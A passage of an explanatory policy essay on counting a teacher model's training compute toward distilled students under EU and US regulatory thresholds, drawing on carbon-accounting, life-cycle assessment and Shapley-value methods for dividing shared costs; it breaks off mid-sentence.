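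Being descended from a model still helps in practice, because a provider must know the reference model well to rely on its assessment. The code presumes that a provider does if it developed the reference model or has all the information a full assessment would need, including the parameters. A company that bought text from a closed model would not normally have this information. So if two companies made equally capable students with systemic risk, the teacher's developer could rely on the teacher's assessment, while the other company would probably have to do a full assessment or find another reference.

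This arrangement works fairly well for pruned students. The rules cover a pruned student because it inherits its teacher's compute, and the provider has less to do if the student proves no more dangerous than the teacher. But a student that starts from random parameters and stays below 10^25 FLOP usually falls outside the code, even if it is just as capable.

### Judging by behavior

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes looking at how far a modified model's behavior has moved from the original's. It argues that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, and compares the problem to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after every part has been replaced.

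Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two ways to judge the change. An evaluator can test both models and compare either their overall abilities or their answers to individual questions. These comparisons can give quite different results. If two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, they have the same score, but one could be right and the other wrong on as many as 400 questions. The second way, which takes less work, is to predict the change from factors such as the type of fine-tuning, the compute and the amount of data. They call for experiments to find out how well these factors predict real changes in behavior. The Commission's one-third limit is a proxy of this kind, and DLA Piper's experience suggests that it could miss important changes.

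The study concerns modified models, but the same tests would work on a student trained from random parameters. If the student behaved almost exactly like its teacher, a regulator could treat the two as one model. If it were much weaker, the regulator would treat it as a new model and judge it on its own compute or capabilities. The pruned student and the student with a random start would be treated the same if they behaved alike, whereas the Commission's guidelines treat them differently.

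The difficulty is deciding how much change is too much. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold because they consider it a legal and political choice. A provider also can't know before training whether a model will change too much. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to put reliable limits on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model. A test of overall similarity could also miss a small but serious change, such as when a student matches its teacher on every school subject but no longer refuses to help with a weapon.

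### The case for and against inheriting status

Status inheritance is easy to apply once the student's parentage is clear. The student's developer only has to know that the teacher is regulated, not whether it took 2 × 10^26 or 5 × 10^26 FLOP or how much text it threw away. The result also does not depend on how many students the teacher has. In the earlier example, where each student was assigned an equal share of the teacher's compute, adding an eighth student brought the whole family below the EU threshold. Under status inheritance, adding more students would not change whether any of them is regulated.

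Establishing parentage can be hard, however. A developer can keep a record of text it samples from a known model, but if it downloads a large collection of web pages, it may not know how many of them a regulated model wrote. New York's definition set no minimum amount of teacher output and did not require the developer to know where it came from. Read literally, the definition could have covered a model whose developer had never deliberately distilled anything, if the model also met the tests of size, cost and capability. A better rule would cover only text that the developer knows, or could easily find out, came from a regulated model.

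It is also hard to decide how many generations to include. If the rule stops after one, developers can avoid it by putting an intermediate model between the teacher and the student. But if regulated status passed down without limit, a large share of the industry's models could eventually have a regulated ancestor, and the rule would no longer single out the few that most need examination.

Weak students are a smaller problem if their providers can contest the classification. In the EU, the provider of a model over 10^25 FLOP can submit benchmark results to show that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The provider of a badly pruned student could do this, but it would have to supply the evidence and carry out its duties until the Commission agreed. The process is less clear if the pruned student is legally the same model as its teacher, because the student then has no classification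 of its own to contest.

Strong students of unregulated teachers are harder to regulate. Under a strict 10^26 threshold, students of a teacher trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP are regulated, but students of one trained with 9 × 10^25 are not. Busbridge and colleagues' experiments suggest that if the two teachers predict text equally well, their students will be about equally good. To cover the smaller teacher's students, a regulator would need a lower threshold for teachers, a test of the students themselves, or a rule that adds the teacher's compute to the student's.

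## Full inheritance of the teacher's training compute

Full inheritance adds all of the teacher's training compute to the student's count, along with the compute the teacher used to generate the student's data. In the budget equation of Busbridge and colleagues, it sets both g and t to 1:

full count ≈ 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_G + 6 N_T D_T

N is again the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens, with subscript S for the student and T for the teacher. D_G is the number of tokens that the teacher writes or scores for the student. In the running example, full inheritance gives 5.14 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about five times the EU threshold and half the American one.

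The teacher's training makes up 93% of this total, so the student's size has little effect on it. A student with 3 billion active parameters instead of 30 billion, trained on the same data, would have a count of 4.98 × 10^25 FLOP, only 3% lower.

No American state law or EU text clearly applies this rule to a student that starts from random parameters, although Technology's Legal Edge interprets the Commission's guidelines as doing so.

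### The argument for it

The argument for full inheritance is that the student's quality depends on the teacher's, which came from the teacher's own training. Epoch AI criticises policies that count only the student's training run, because the teacher's compute "largely determines what the student model can learn".

The European Commission counts discarded samples because the provider needed them to find the ones it kept. The same reasoning applies to the teacher's training, because without it the teacher's weights would be random and its text would be useless.

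The rest of the argument is that if a law counts only the final run, a company can evade it by spending most of its compute on a teacher, training a small student from that teacher and reporting only the student's figure. In the example, the developer would report 3.5% of the compute that went into the two models.

### Casper, Bailey and Schreier's principles

Casper and colleagues make the fullest published case for counting upstream work. They propose seven principles for laws that use compute or cost thresholds. The main one is that a developer should count all the compute it uses to develop a model.

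Under the proposed rules, three common reasons do not justify leaving compute out of a model's total. The first is that the model could in theory have been produced without the operation, as with multiplications by zero that the hardware performs anyway. The second is that the work was not part of the model's own training, which would exclude preparing data and training a teacher. The third is that nothing from the work ended up in the model, as when a developer trains several versions and keeps only the best.

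This goes further than full inheritance. If the developer in the example trained three versions of the student and released one, its count would be 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Casper and colleagues criticise the Frontier Model Forum for excluding discarded versions and counting only parts that a developer trains together end to end. They think these exclusions would let developers omit a substantial part of their work.

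They also want separate thresholds for compute and cost. With a single threshold, a developer could stay under it by changing the mix of model-written text, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute, and human-written text, which is expensive but takes none. A cost threshold also helps when a developer buys a teacher's outputs, since the developer knows what it paid but may not know how much compute the seller used.

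Developers would have to submit an itemised report that an auditor could check, and justify every estimate and exemption. Such a report would be useful under any attribution rule. If the example developer listed 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP for training the student, 1.6 × 10^24 for generating data and 4.8 × 10^25 for training the teacher, a regulator could apply the own-run rule, the generation rule or full inheritance to the same report, and could change the rule later without asking for new data.

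#### The exemption for open resources

Casper and colleagues would exempt the compute behind open models and datasets that a developer gets from others for free. Their reasons are that the amount of compute is often impossible to find out, and that anyone can already use these resources, so they set a minimum level of capability available to everyone.

They worry that a developer could exploit this by publishing a half-finished model, downloading it again and counting only the remaining work. They therefore suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released openly in, say, the six months before it began developing the new model. Companies that formally collaborate on a model would count as one developer, so they could not avoid the rule by passing open checkpoints to each other.

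The principles give the example student very different totals depending on where the teacher's text came from:

| Source of the text | What counts | Student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own closed teacher | Everything | 5.14 × 10^25 |
| The developer's own teacher, released openly three months before work on the student began | Everything, with the six-month exception | 5.14 × 10^25 |
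| Another company's closed teacher, paid for by the token | Student's training and generation | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Another developer's open teacher, run by the student's developer | Student's training and generation | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| A free dataset that someone else generated | Student's training | 1.8 × 10^24 |

The row for paid text involves some interpretation. Casper and colleagues count compute that a developer incurs through purchases, and they discuss estimating the compute that a closed model uses to answer queries. They do not mention adding the compute used to train that model. On this reading, they support full inheritance only when the student's developer or a formal partner trained the teacher.

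The exemption makes sense if the count is meant to measure a developer's resources, but less sense if it is meant to indicate capability, because two identical students could have totals that differ by a factor of 15. Erben and colleagues argue that a measurement rule should not distinguish between companies that generate their data and companies that acquire it, and they avoid the distinction by excluding data-generation compute in both cases.

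The difficulty of finding information is also a weak reason when the open teacher's developer has published the model's parameter and token counts, since anyone can then estimate its training compute with a one-line calculation. The point about a minimum level of capability is better, because if people can already download the teacher, a weaker student adds little new danger, though it may be cheaper to run.

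Casper and colleagues do not define "open". A regulator could borrow the definition in the Commission's guidelines, which was written for a different exemption. Under that definition, the parameters, the architecture and information about usage must be public, and the provider must not make money from access. A model that is free for academics but not for large companies would fail this test, while one with optional paid support would pass.

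The exemption also applies when a developer reuses an open model's parameters. Suppose the example teacher were open and another company pruned it to 30 billion parameters. Under the principles, the pruned model's count would include only the retraining and any scoring by the teacher, at most 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, which make no exception for open parameters, the count would be about 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Casper and colleagues concede that regulators may want a special rule for open models that are already over a threshold, because modest further training can change such a model substantially.

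### How well the count tracks capability

A student's compute count under full inheritance is a poor measure of how much it gained from its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's compute helps the student only through the quality of the teacher's outputs. The student also has to be large enough to learn from those outputs.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects estimates of how much compute distillation saves. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. At that rate, the example student is about as good as a model trained without a teacher on 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's full-inheritance count is over eleven times that amount.

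The mismatch is worse when the student uses the teacher very little. Suppose a university group trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and then on 5,000 worked solutions of 1,000 tokens each from the example teacher. Generating the solutions takes only 4 × 10^18 FLOP, but full inheritance adds 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the teacher's training, the same amount as for a student trained on trillions of the teacher's tokens. The model's count rises about 8,000-fold, from well below the lowest EU threshold to above the threshold for systemic risk.

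Pistillo and Villalobos regard distillation as a loophole in compute thresholds, but they do not propose adding the teacher's compute to the student's. Their two solutions are status inheritance and lowering the threshold by the factor by which distillation reduces compute, which they put at up to ten. With a tenfold reduction, a distilled model would face a threshold of 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. The example student, whose own training used 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, would exceed the EU threshold but not the American one.

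A lower threshold can be applied without knowing how much compute the teacher took. It also covers students whose teachers are just below the normal threshold. But a tenfold reduction is probably too much for a typical student. Several of the examples used to support it compare the sizes of the two models, not the compute needed to reach the same performance. TinyBERT, for instance, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but this does not show that training an equally good model without a teacher would take 7.5 times as much compute. The lower threshold would also apply in full to a student trained on only a few thousand of the teacher's answers.

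### How far necessity goes

The teacher's training was necessary, but that does not settle whether to count it, because a rule that counted everything necessary would have no obvious place to stop. The developer may also have needed failed experiments to find a training method that worked, and earlier models to write the code or filter the data. Chip design takes computing too.

The student also often did not need this particular teacher. If five models on the market could have written equally good solutions, its developer could have used any of them. Suppose one of the five took 10^25 FLOP to train and another took 10^26. The student's compute count could vary almost tenfold depending on which one the developer chose, even if its abilities stayed the same.

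A narrower rule would count the teacher's training compute only if the developer trained the teacher in order to make the student. This would cover a teacher trained only for distillation and never released, where the argument from necessity is strongest. But companies rarely train a large model for a single purpose, and a regulator would have to rely on their account of why they trained it.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

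Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, as their main example of a cheap final training run that obscures the cost of an expensive project. DeepSeek said that training V3 cost less than $6 million. Casper and colleagues argue that the true cost was much greater because this figure leaves out the training of R1, a stronger reasoning model that DeepSeek used as V3's teacher.

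According to its technical reports, DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, which is V3 after pre-training but before post-training. During V3's post-training, DeepSeek used an internal version of R1 to write solutions to mathematics, coding and logic problems. The V3 report, published a month before the R1 report, does not identify the base model for that internal version. If it was V3-Base, as with the released R1, then most of the teacher's training was V3's own pre-training, whose cost was already included in the $6 million.

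V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI puts the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental sibling of R1, at a fifth of that, or about 6.6 × 10^23. Taking R1-Zero as a stand-in for the internal teacher, and ignoring the small amounts for generation and the rest of post-training, the possible counts for V3 are:

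| Method | Calculation | V3's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| V3's own training only | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Adding the teacher's full total | 3.3 × 10^24 + 3.9 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Counting the shared pre-training once | 3.3 × 10^24 + 6.6 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^24 |

Adding the two models' totals more than doubles V3's count, but the teacher actually added only about 20%. The example therefore supports full inheritance less than Casper and colleagues suggest. Their point about research and failed experiments is stronger, because these could have cost a great deal. However, DeepSeek stated in the V3 report that its figure excluded them.

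The two models also show that a rule cannot simply follow the names of models. DeepSeek reused part of V3's post-training data when it trained the released R1, so each model appears in the other's ancestry. If V3's total includes R1's total, and R1's total includes V3's, then

V3's total = V3's own training + R1's own training + V3's total

and no finite number satisfies the equation. The solution is to count training runs instead of named models. Each run has a date, and a run can only draw on what existed before it, so the ancestry never circles back.

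Dates also matter when a teacher is still in training. Epoch AI notes that Meta "codistilled" one of its Llama 4 models, meaning that the student and its larger teacher trained together. The student can then benefit only from the training its teacher had completed by the last output the student used. If the example teacher had written all of its text halfway through its own training, the student should inherit 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, not the full 4.8 × 10^25.

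### Teachers of teachers

If the example teacher had learned from an older model, the argument from necessity would also apply to that model and to any models before it. The full formula is therefore recursive, because each teacher's term includes its own training compute and the term for any teacher it learned from.

Counting earlier teachers may not change the totals much at the frontier. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. If each teacher in the example's ancestry took four times as much compute as the one before it, all the earlier teachers together would add at most a third of the last teacher's compute, or 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, however long the chain. The student's total would rise from 5.14 × 10^25 to at most about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

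The total keeps growing even if the models stay the same size. Suppose a developer trains a model like the example student without any teacher, uses it to write 2 trillion tokens for a second model of the same size, uses the second to teach a third, and so on. Each new model adds 1.92 × 10^24 FLOP to the count. The fifth model's total is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the sixth's is 1.14 × 10^25, which exceeds the EU threshold. The sixth might be no better than the fifth, and none of the training runs came near the threshold.

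### Repairs and their costs

Adding up the counts for a family of students inflates the total, because each count includes the teacher's full training compute. This doesn't matter if the counts are used only for a threshold, since a regulator checking whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP has no reason to add its count to another model's. Anyone estimating how much compute a company or country has used should instead add up the training runs or divide the teacher's compute among its students.

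#### A minimum contribution

A regulator could ignore a teacher that contributed very little. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a similar minimum for fine-tuning, which they would count only if it used more than 15% of the original training compute. They chose 15% because, under a widely used scaling law, about 14.4% more compute lowers a model's prediction error by 2%, the smallest improvement clearly distinguishable from random variation.

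The same figure could apply to teachers, so that a teacher's own training counted only if the teacher supplied at least 15% of the student's training tokens. The university group's 5,000 solutions would then not trigger inheritance, while the example student, at 20%, would still inherit all of its teacher's training compute. The drawback is that the student's total would jump sharply at the threshold, from 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP with 1.4 trillion tokens from the teacher to 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP with 1.5 trillion.

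A minimum based on quantity would also miss some influential teachers. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data. The fine-tuning took about 2% as much compute as the original training. In Casper and colleagues' own example, DeepSeek-V3, the minimum would exclude the teacher because all of the model's post-training took about 0.2% of its chip time.

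Measuring the teacher's share of each training stage separately would make the rule cover R1 again. But the rule would also cover the university group again if the group used its 5,000 solutions in a separate final stage.

Under California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A minimum like this on the later developer's own work protects small developers and is easy to check. Applied to distillation, it would exempt the example student, whose small final training run is the kind that full inheritance is meant to catch.

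#### A limit on generations

Counting only the direct teacher would keep the records manageable. If each model took four times as much compute as its teacher, this would leave out only the 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP of earlier training.

As with status inheritance, a developer can get around such a limit by putting a small model in the middle. Suppose the example teacher writes text for an intermediate model the size of the student, which then writes 2 trillion tokens for the final student. With a limit of one generation, the final student's total is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. With a limit of two, it is 5.3 × 10^25, because the count then includes the large teacher. A developer could get around a limit of two by using two intermediate models. A better rule would ignore small ancestors instead of distant ones, for instance any model whose own training took less than a tenth of the threshold. The developer would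 still have to trace the whole ancestry to find the large ones.

#### Counting each run once

To avoid double counting, a developer can list every distinct training and generation run in the student's ancestry, including the student's own, and add up the list:

full count = sum of the compute of all distinct runs in the ancestry

Erben and colleagues recommend the same treatment for merged models. If a developer specialises several copies of one base model and then averages their parameters, it counts the base model's training compute once and adds that of each specialised copy.

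This is the soundest of the repairs, but it needs more information than a single total from each supplier. Suppose a student learns from two companies' models, with totals of 3 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If both companies started from the same open model, which took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the two teachers together took 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, rather than the 5.5 × 10^25 obtained by adding their totals. The student's developer can find this out only if both companies disclose how they built their models, which they may consider a trade secret.

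A simpler method would count only the teacher that took the most compute to train, which removes the need to look for overlaps. Erben and colleagues suggest a similar approach for models assembled from existing parameters. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they know of no evidence that this happens.

All of these repairs depend on knowing which models were the teachers. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tests SCOUT, a method meant to identify a student's teacher by comparing the models' answers to a set of prompts. With 200 prompts, it found the right teacher for 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, SCOUT did not name another model for any student.

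The researchers had distilled these students themselves and had not trained them further, so results could be worse for a commercial model that has gone through several more stages of training. The method also needs the true teacher among its candidates, so it can't identify one that a company has kept secret. It could help a regulator challenge a developer that leaves a known teacher out of its report, but the regulator would still have to get the teacher's training compute from whoever trained it.

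## How life-cycle assessment and carbon accounting divide shared costs

Full inheritance counts all of a teacher's training compute toward every student, while the own-run and generation rules count none of it. Environmental accountants have long needed something in between, because many industrial processes make several products at once. Life-cycle assessment adds up the resources used and emissions produced over a product's life, from raw materials to disposal. Carbon accounting does much the same for a company's greenhouse gases. Both have written rules for dividing shared resources or emissions, and most proposals for teacher compute resemble one of these rules.

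### One farm, two products

A cow gives milk only after she has had a calf, and dairy farms sell their spare calves and old cows for beef. Nobody can measure how much of a herd's methane came from making the milk, because the farm could not have produced the milk without the calves. This is a joint-cost problem, so any division of the total is a convention, though some conventions are better justified than others.

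Suppose a farm emits 1,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e, a unit that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale) in a year. It sells 1,000 tonnes of milk at €0.50 a kilogram and 30 tonnes of live animals at €3 a kilogram. An accountant could divide the emissions by mass, by price, or by the feed energy that each product requires. For the last of these, *Quantification of the Environmental Impact of Feeding Yeast Probiotic Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, a study of dairy cows, gives a standard formula:

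milk's share = 1 − 6.04 × (mass of animals sold ÷ mass of milk sold)

| Allocation key | Milk's share | CO2e per kg of milk | CO2e per kg of animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 97.1% | 1.26 kg | 1.26 kg |
| Price | 84.7% | 1.10 kg | 6.6 kg |
| Feed energy | 81.9% | 1.06 kg | 7.9 kg |

The choice of allocation key changes the milk's footprint by less than a fifth but the meat's by more than a factor of six. Minor products are always the most sensitive to this choice, and a student model is often a minor product of its teacher, which may also serve millions of paying customers.

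Dairy studies use all three keys. *Spatially Resolved Greenhouse Gas Emissions of U.S. Milk Production in 2020* allocates impact by energy, assigning 81% to milk. *Nutritional Life Cycle Assessment of Cow Milk in Northern Italy* allocates by mass, and *Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Large-Scale Dairy Farms* allocates by revenue. Le Féon, Aubin and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation factors for meat coproducts*, blame such differences for the meat industry's difficulty in agreeing on a method.

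### The ISO order of preference

ISO 14044, the international standard for life-cycle assessment, ranks the ways to handle a process that serves several products. Practitioners should first try to avoid dividing its impacts between the products, either by splitting the process into parts that each serve one product or by expanding the system they study. If neither works, they should divide the impacts according to a physical relationship between the products and the inputs. If they can't establish one, they may use another relationship, such as price.

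Splitting the process works well for generation compute, which the developer can log separately for each student. It does not work for the teacher's training, because a single run serves every later use.

Expanding the system usually means subtracting the environmental burden of whatever a by-product replaces. *Environmental management* (2020), ISO's amendment to the standard, gives the example of a plant that burns fuel to make both heat and electricity. The accountant subtracts the emissions of generating that electricity elsewhere from the plant's total and assigns the rest to the heat.

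To apply this method to a teacher, the accountant would subtract from the teacher's total the compute needed to serve its customers some other way. Suppose the example teacher has only two uses, the student and a chatbot, and that a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would have been good enough for the chatbot. The accountant would assign the remaining 8 × 10^24 FLOP to the student, bringing the student's total to 1.14 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. If the chatbot had needed 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the student's total would be 6.4 × 10^24, below the threshold. The result therefore depends on a guess about how much compute a model that nobody trained would have needed. ISO lists this as a weakness of the method, since different assumptions about what a by-product replaces can give very different results.

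A physical key can be used only if the operator can vary the products independently and doing so changes the inputs. ISO's example is a reaction between ammonia and ethylene oxide that makes three chemicals at once. Operators control the mixture of products by changing the proportions of the ingredients, so an accountant can work out what each product needs.

The teacher's training meets only the first condition. A teacher can write more tokens for students and fewer for customers, but its training compute stays at 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Sharing out this compute by token count is therefore a convention, although it resembles a physical key, and it belongs with price in the last step of ISO's order.

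Dividing emissions by price can give very different shares from dividing them by mass. *Attributional and consequential interpretations of the ISO 14044* (Weidema, 2018), a record of discussions about revising the standard, gives the example of a smelter that produces copper and a little gold. With 1,000 tonnes of copper at $10,000 a tonne and 50 kilograms of gold at $100,000 a kilogram, the gold is assigned a third of the emissions by price but only 0.005% by mass. Dividing by price also requires a price, and a company that trains a student on its own teacher's text never sells that text.

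ISO acknowledges that allocation methods "reflect value choices, intentionally or unintentionally". In the British edition, *BS EN ISO 14044:2006+A2:2020* (2020), the UK's expert committee warns that readers could interpret the amendment's new annex as contradicting the standard's order of preference.

#### Waste

GHG Protocol's *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard*, a widely used guide to carbon accounting, divides all of a facility's emissions among the products it sells and assigns none to its waste. If the waste later becomes marketable, the standard treats it as a product and assigns it a share.

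The European Commission treats discarded samples the same way, assigning the compute for the whole batch to the samples the developer keeps. Under the second half of the waste rule, text that a developer stores for later models should receive its own share of the generation compute.

### What changes because the student exists

Attributional life-cycle assessment assigns a product a share of the world's existing environmental burdens, dividing them by what Weidema calls a "normative rule". Consequential life-cycle assessment estimates what would change if demand for the product changed, and includes an activity only to the extent that the activity would change.

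An attributional accountant divides a flight's fuel among its passengers, while a consequential accountant counts only the fuel that one more passenger adds. That amount is small because the plane would have flown anyway, but over several years, enough extra passengers lead the airline to add flights.

If the teacher would have existed anyway, the example student adds only its own training and the generation of its data, 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The generation rule gives the same figure, and the consequential approach is probably the best argument for that rule. If the developer trained the teacher only to make this student, the student adds 5.14 × 10^25 FLOP, as under full inheritance. If the developer extended the teacher's training from 15 to 20 trillion tokens only to improve the student, the extra training adds 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 1.54 × 10^25.

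The consequential count therefore relies on the developer's account of why it trained the teacher, and it can leave some compute out of every student's count. Suppose a developer trains a teacher for ten students and would still have trained it for any nine of them. No single student changed the decision, so no student's count includes the teacher's training.

Long-run effects are even harder to estimate. According to Weidema's record, long-term changes in production capacity usually have far more impact than short-term changes in output. If sales of training data encourage companies to build larger teachers, each sale has an effect that the generation rule leaves out, but nobody could reliably estimate that effect for one student.

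### Recycled material and public data

Under the cut-off rule, a company that uses recycled material counts the emissions from recycling it but none from the original production, which stay with the first product. The GHG Protocol treats recycling in much the same way. A bottle maker that buys recycled plastic counts the emissions from the recycling process. At the disposal stage, the company whose bottles were recycled counts only the emissions from recovering them. The American milk study applies a cut-off to manure by assigning emissions from storing it to the cows and emissions from spreading it on fields to the crops.

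The Commission's exemption for public synthetic data resembles a cut-off. By analogy, a developer that downloads the teacher's text should still count any work it does to make the text usable, such as running a model to pick the best answers.

The resemblance to recycling is closest for text that the teacher generated for another purpose, such as old chatbot conversations. It is weaker for a dataset generated for training, because that dataset was never a leftover. Another difference is that in recycling the first product carries the original burden, whereas if a company generates and publishes a dataset but never trains a model on it, the generation compute counts toward no model.

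ISO describes an alternative in which the first product gets a credit for the new material that its recycled material replaces. The next product to use the recycled material then takes on a burden of the same size. A regulator could likewise let a developer that trains on text it generated subtract the generation compute after publishing the text, but would then have to add that compute to the total of whoever used the text next.

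### Spreading the cost of equipment

A factory's machines serve many products over many years. Life-cycle studies usually spread the emissions from making a machine over its working life. Attieh, Mickus and colleagues (2026), in *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?*, do this for the chips in their study of distilled translation models:

share of manufacturing = manufacturing emissions × hours used ÷ (lifetime in hours × fraction of time in use)

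They assume that manufacturing a chip emits 150 kg of CO2e, that the chip lasts five years, and that a chip used for training is in use 80% of the time. A training run that occupies the chip for 100 hours is therefore assigned about 0.43 kg of the manufacturing emissions.

A teacher is a similar kind of asset. If the example teacher generates 100 trillion tokens before its developer retires it, the student's 2 trillion tokens are 2% of its output and account for 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP of the teacher's training compute. However, the developer would have to forecast that total, which could be far lower if a competitor overtakes the model after three months.

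GHG Protocol tells companies to report all the emissions from producing equipment in the year they buy it, instead of spreading them over several years, even if their figures then jump from year to year. This approach would suit a rule about companies instead of models, because a developer would count all of the teacher's compute in one year and none in later years. The treatment of equipment may change, since a working group's draft plan from GHG Protocol (2025) listed it among the matters under revision.

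### Counting the same tonne more than once

GHG Protocol sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is what the company emits itself, scope 2 comes from generating the energy it buys, and scope 3 is everything else in its supply chain and in the use of its products. The standard works through an electricity supply chain in which a mine emits 5 tonnes of CO2e and a power station emits 100:

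| Company | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Total (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mine | 5 | 0 | 100 | 105 |
| Power station | 100 | 0 | 5 | 105 |
| Grid operator | 0 | 10 | 95 | 105 |
| Customer | 0 | 90 | 15 | 105 |

The four companies report a total of 420 tonnes, although only 105 were emitted. GHG Protocol accepts this because each company can help reduce the emissions. The customer can use less electricity, and the power station can change its fuel. But GHG Protocol warns against adding scope 3 figures across companies to find a region's total. Its *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* adds that a company should never count the same emission twice in its own report. Likewise, a student's count should include each training run in its ancestry only once.

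Full inheritance works like scope 3. If one company trains the example teacher and generates the text, and another trains the student, the second company's own compute is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and its supply chain's is 4.96 × 10^25 FLOP. If companies report the two figures separately, a regulator can still find the industry's total compute by adding up only each company's own compute.

Overlap stops being acceptable when money depends on the figures. Under the GHG Protocol, if a reduction in emissions earns a credit, contracts should specify which company owns it. A tax on training compute, or a tradable allowance, would also need to specify who owns each operation.

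### The Shapley value

Game theory has a well-known method for dividing a shared cost, the Shapley value. Imagine that the users join one at a time, each paying whatever it adds to the cost of serving those already there. A user's Shapley value is its average payment over every possible order of joining. For n users, where c(S) is the cost of serving only the group S,

user i's share = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ c(S with i) − c(S) ]

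with the sum running over every group S that does not include i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

Suppose three students learn from the example teacher but do not all need one so good. Student A could have managed with a teacher trained on 5 trillion tokens (1.2 × 10^25 FLOP) and B with one trained on 10 trillion (2.4 × 10^25), while C needs the full 20 trillion (4.8 × 10^25). A better teacher also serves the less demanding students, so the cost of any group is that of its most demanding member. In units of 10^25 FLOP, the students add:

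| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| A, C, B | 1.2 | 0 | 3.6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| **Average** | **0.4** | **1.0** | **3.4** |

The shares add up to 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the teacher's actual training compute. Each of the three students is assigned a third of the compute for the first 5 trillion tokens. B and C are each assigned half of the compute for the next 5 trillion, and C is assigned all of the compute for the last 10 trillion.

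If all three students need the full teacher, whichever joins first adds 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the other two add nothing. Each comes first in a third of the orders, so each is charged 1.6 × 10^25. The Shapley value therefore splits a cost equally when it is the same for any group of users, even a single user. *FaasMeter* (2024), which measures the energy use of programs that share a server, splits the server's idle power evenly among the programs on this principle.

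Full inheritance assigns each student all of the teacher's compute, as if that student were the first to use the teacher. When the teacher already exists, consequential assessment treats each student as the last to use it and counts only the compute that student adds. The Shapley value averages a student's added compute over every order in which the students could have started using the teacher.

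*Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) lists the method's four principles: a user that adds no cost is assigned none, users that add the same costs are assigned equal shares, the shares add up to the total, and a user's share of two combined costs is the sum of its shares of each. Full inheritance breaks the third principle whenever a teacher has more than one student.

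These principles do not define who counts as a user. If the chatbot's customers also need the full teacher and count as one user, each of the three students is assigned a quarter of the teacher's training compute instead of a third. If each customer counts separately, the students are assigned almost none of it. The equal split also does not depend on how much each student uses the teacher, so a student that needs the full teacher for 5,000 answers is assigned as much as one that takes 2 trillion tokens.

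Exact calculation soon becomes impractical too, because 20 users can form about a million groups. *FaasMeter* uses an approximation. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025) describes a faster method that can divide responsibility for carbon emissions among thousands of participants in a power grid within five minutes. For teachers, knowing what teacher each student would otherwise have needed is a bigger obstacle than speed.

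### How AI footprint studies assign the teacher

Recent studies of distillation count the footprint of generating the teacher's outputs, but they differ on how much of its training footprint to include, partly because they have different data. Attieh and colleagues assign a fraction λ of the teacher's training footprint to a student. In their main experiments, they trained small translation models themselves and set λ to 1, as if the teacher existed only to make the student. They mention 1/K as an option for a teacher with K students. For students of Qwen3, a family of existing language models, they set λ to 0 because they could not determine the footprint of the teachers' pre-training.

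Even with λ at 0, the teacher accounted for most of the emissions. When a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters was distilled into one with 0.6 billion for English-to-Spanish translation, preparing the teacher's data emitted about 1,050 grams of CO2e. Training the student on the generated translations emitted 19 grams.

Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, measured the electricity used at each stage with a teacher of 32 billion parameters. Generating the text took 10.6 kWh, and training a 7-billion-parameter student on it took 16.6. Training the same student on the original datasets took 18.45 kWh, so the teacher's text saved 1.85 kWh per student. They calculate how many students must share the text before it pays for itself:

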